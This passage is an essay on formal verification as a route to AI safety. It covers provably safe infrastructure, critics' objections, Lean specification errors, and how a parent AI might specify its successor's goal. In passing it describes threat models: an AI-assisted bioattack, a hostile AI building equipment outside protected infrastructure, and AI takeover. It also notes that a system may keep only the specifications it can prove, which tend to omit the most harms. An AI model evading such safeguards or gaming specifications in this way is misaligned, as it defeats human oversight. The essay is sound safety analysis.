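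Two other methods avoid defining harm in full. A cautious formula can forbid much more than necessary, such as any influence on the world outside a laboratory, but this also rules out useful work. Alternatively, the designers can write the formula for the whole system instead of for each part. Nobody can write down which pictures contain a pedestrian, but a formula can require the distance between a car and a pedestrian to stay above zero. This second method seems the most promising, though it works best for physical damage, because it is hard to think of a similar measure for deception.

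### Proving what machines cannot do

Tegmark and Omohundro put more weight on limiting what any AI system can cause. They discuss a terrorist group that asks an AI system to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads the group's message through automated accounts. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could block the attack at each stage. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain pathogens, and a computer chip with a proof that it stops working outside a permitted area.

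None of these proofs requires anyone to define the right goal. The synthesiser's specification needs a list of forbidden sequences, which is difficult to write, but biologists can discuss and extend it. The proofs would also hold against an adversary much cleverer than the designers. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes the general point that a proof about a verified system can rule out an attack nobody has foreseen, provided people have written down what they want to protect.

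AI theorem proving has advanced quickly since then. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. By November 2026, according to the blog Xena, Anthropic had used AI to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist used ordinary AI subscriptions to build a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The specialist warns that other people may not be able to repeat the result. The system's layers also have different grades of verification.

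Funding and attention have moved towards security. ARIA's programme on safeguarded AI invited proposals in 2026 for using AI and formal proof against cyberattacks, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, which aims to build the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Such software can fail to keep customers apart when their queries share a processor. A newsletter on guaranteed safe AI also turned more explicitly to security, as announced in *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025).

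Some researchers work on the models themselves. The announcement *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (2026) describes methods by Gagandeep Singh, of the University of Illinois, for certifying how likely a model is to write insecure code or have a catastrophic conversation. This is closer to alignment, but any certificate about catastrophic conversations depends on somebody's definition of one.

Tegmark wants to make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative bound on its risk, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. The comparison supports testing as much as proof, because drug companies measure side effects in trials on patients rather than deriving them from a formula.

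### What the critics say, and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works on complete sets of rules and symbols, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even with complete rules, he doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive a strong guarantee. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods.

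Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists do have complete rules for everyday life, in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Another commenter argued that somebody who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. A third thought that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point correctly from the same theory. Both may be correct. In that case the rules exist but no verifier can use them, so verifiers have to use engineers' approximate models, which people trust because they have tested them.

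Biology is further from having usable rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40 per cent of RNA is unknown, and that some recently discovered RNA in the gut folds into rectangles for unknown reasons. He welcomes verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

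A commenter on Dickson's post has a better objection, because it needs no physics or biology. The commenter thinks it is feasible to prove a program secure against attack, but not to prove it harmless to everything else. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state the requirement that it never damage any other system on the internet, the programmer would need to describe every machine the program might ever contact, including bugs that nobody has found. For example, some old database server has an undiscovered bug that a sequence of ordinary requests will trigger.

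Omohundro replies that he wants to protect the infrastructure, and that people should design systems so that they can be verified. For the database, this means replacing the old server with one that provably survives any sequence of requests, so nobody has to prove the visiting program harmless. This is a good answer for machines, because surviving any sequence of requests is a property of one program, but it doesn't extend to people. The things Omohundro says need protecting include social mechanisms that resist manipulation, and nobody can replace the people in them with verified ones.

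Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment underground or in space, away from any protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His plan ultimately requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the years before that to be the most dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system can take over only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But those models may not be enough for a safety proof. A successful plan may need a good model of only a small part of the world, whereas the proof has to cover everything the successor might do.

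Their other reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can examine them. A developer who relies on tests assumes that the future will resemble the tests, and may never write that assumption down. The critics' objection is therefore a reason to read "guaranteed" as "guaranteed if the model is right", but not a reason to prefer testing.

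The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* favours formal methods, but it describes the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving the AI system correct as the most extreme straw man. When Omohundro was asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he answered by describing his work on infrastructure. Such work is a sensible plan for people who face an AI system they can't trust. A parent that wants to hand over control to a successor needs more, because limits on the successor's actions don't establish that its goal is right.

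### How formal statements go wrong in mathematics

Mathematicians have exact definitions and long practice in stating things precisely, so their mistakes suggest how hard the job will be elsewhere. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and reports an error only when someone submits a proof.

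In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13 per cent, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, and Buzzard suspects the company published before all of it was ready. But a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily believe that it had checked a proof of the conjecture.

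Long statements are harder to compare with what people mean. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on 5,600 lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has checked. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that an AI system built by Axiom proved the theorem. This makes sense because a classification is a claim that a list is complete. If one of the groups on the list were wrongly defined, the real group would probably be missing, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof would exist.

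Safety specifications usually fail by leaving something out. If the author forgets a kind of harm, the theorem becomes weaker and easier to prove. The proof can then succeed without anything looking wrong. This is how lean-zip came to have no theorem about the part that opens archives. A parent system that tries many specifications and keeps those it can prove will therefore tend to keep the ones that omit the most.

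Most software doesn't have even a faulty specification, as Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois argues in his 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. AI may make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose formulas, criticise them and look for cases where two candidate formulas give different results. For example, one definition of harm might include a painful injection that prevents a disease, and another might not. People often find it easier to judge such a case than to write the rule. However, they would see only the cases that the AI system selected, which is a weakness if that system is the parent.

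### Specifying the successor relative to its parent

A parent might avoid the problem by never saying what the right goal is. Compiler writers already do this, since the source program determines what the compiled one should do. Two of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples are similar. In one, an AI system translates a C program into another language, and the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security faults.

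Applied literally to successors, this rules out improvement in anything but speed. If the successor must do in every situation what the parent would have done, it can't find a better move. So the parent has to ask for the same goal and allow different behaviour. Suppose the parent scores outcomes with a readable function U. It could require this:

For every situation s, the successor's action in s scores at least as high on U as the parent's would.

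The formula refers to U without defining or justifying it, so nobody has to define harm again. But U scores outcomes, so applying it to an action requires predicting what the action will lead to. Suppose the parent's model rates a chemical as safe, and the successor discovers that it is poisonous. If the formula uses the parent's predictions, it may count the successor's decision to avoid the chemical as a mistake. If it uses the successor's predictions, the self-reference problem returns, because the parent has to trust conclusions that the successor hasn't reached yet.

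The parent can instead require only that the successor contain the same function U and choose the action it predicts will score highest. This may be quite easy to prove if the code is readable. The proof would be a real achievement because it would rule out the slow corruption of the goal that worried Fallenstein. If the parent is a trained network, nobody can yet write this requirement as a formula, because nobody can locate U in the weights.

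Even a perfect proof that a successor has the same goal as its builder doesn't show that the goal is the one the programmer intended. Suppose a programmer building the first agent types 15 where the goal should have 12, so that the agent looks for two numbers that add to 8 and multiply to 15. The agent builds a successor and proves that it has exactly the same goal. The proof is valid, but the successor writes 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 6, and later successors built the same way repeat the error.

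The argument for the whole chain is an induction:

1. The first agent has the right goal.
2. If an agent has the right goal, so does its successor.
3. Therefore every agent in the chain has the right goal.

A specification relative to the parent covers only line 2. Line 1 has to come from people, and it is as hard for them to state as it would have been for the successor. Checking it may be easier, because the first agent is probably the simplest in the chain and the only one that people designed themselves. They can test that agent, read its goal if its code is readable, and correct it before it builds anything.

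In Dalrymple and colleagues' other example, an AI system rewrites old software to remove its bugs. The specification is what the program was *meant* to do, rather than what it does, and the AI system infers this from the code and works it out with the people who use the program. Similarly, if a parent may have the wrong goal, somebody would have to decide which parts of its behaviour are mistakes.

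The parent can't be expected to do this. If its goal specifies 15, then by its own standard 3 and 5 is the right answer and a successor that wrote 2 and 6 would be faulty. The parent would be right, by that standard, to reject the successor, and it could prove this.
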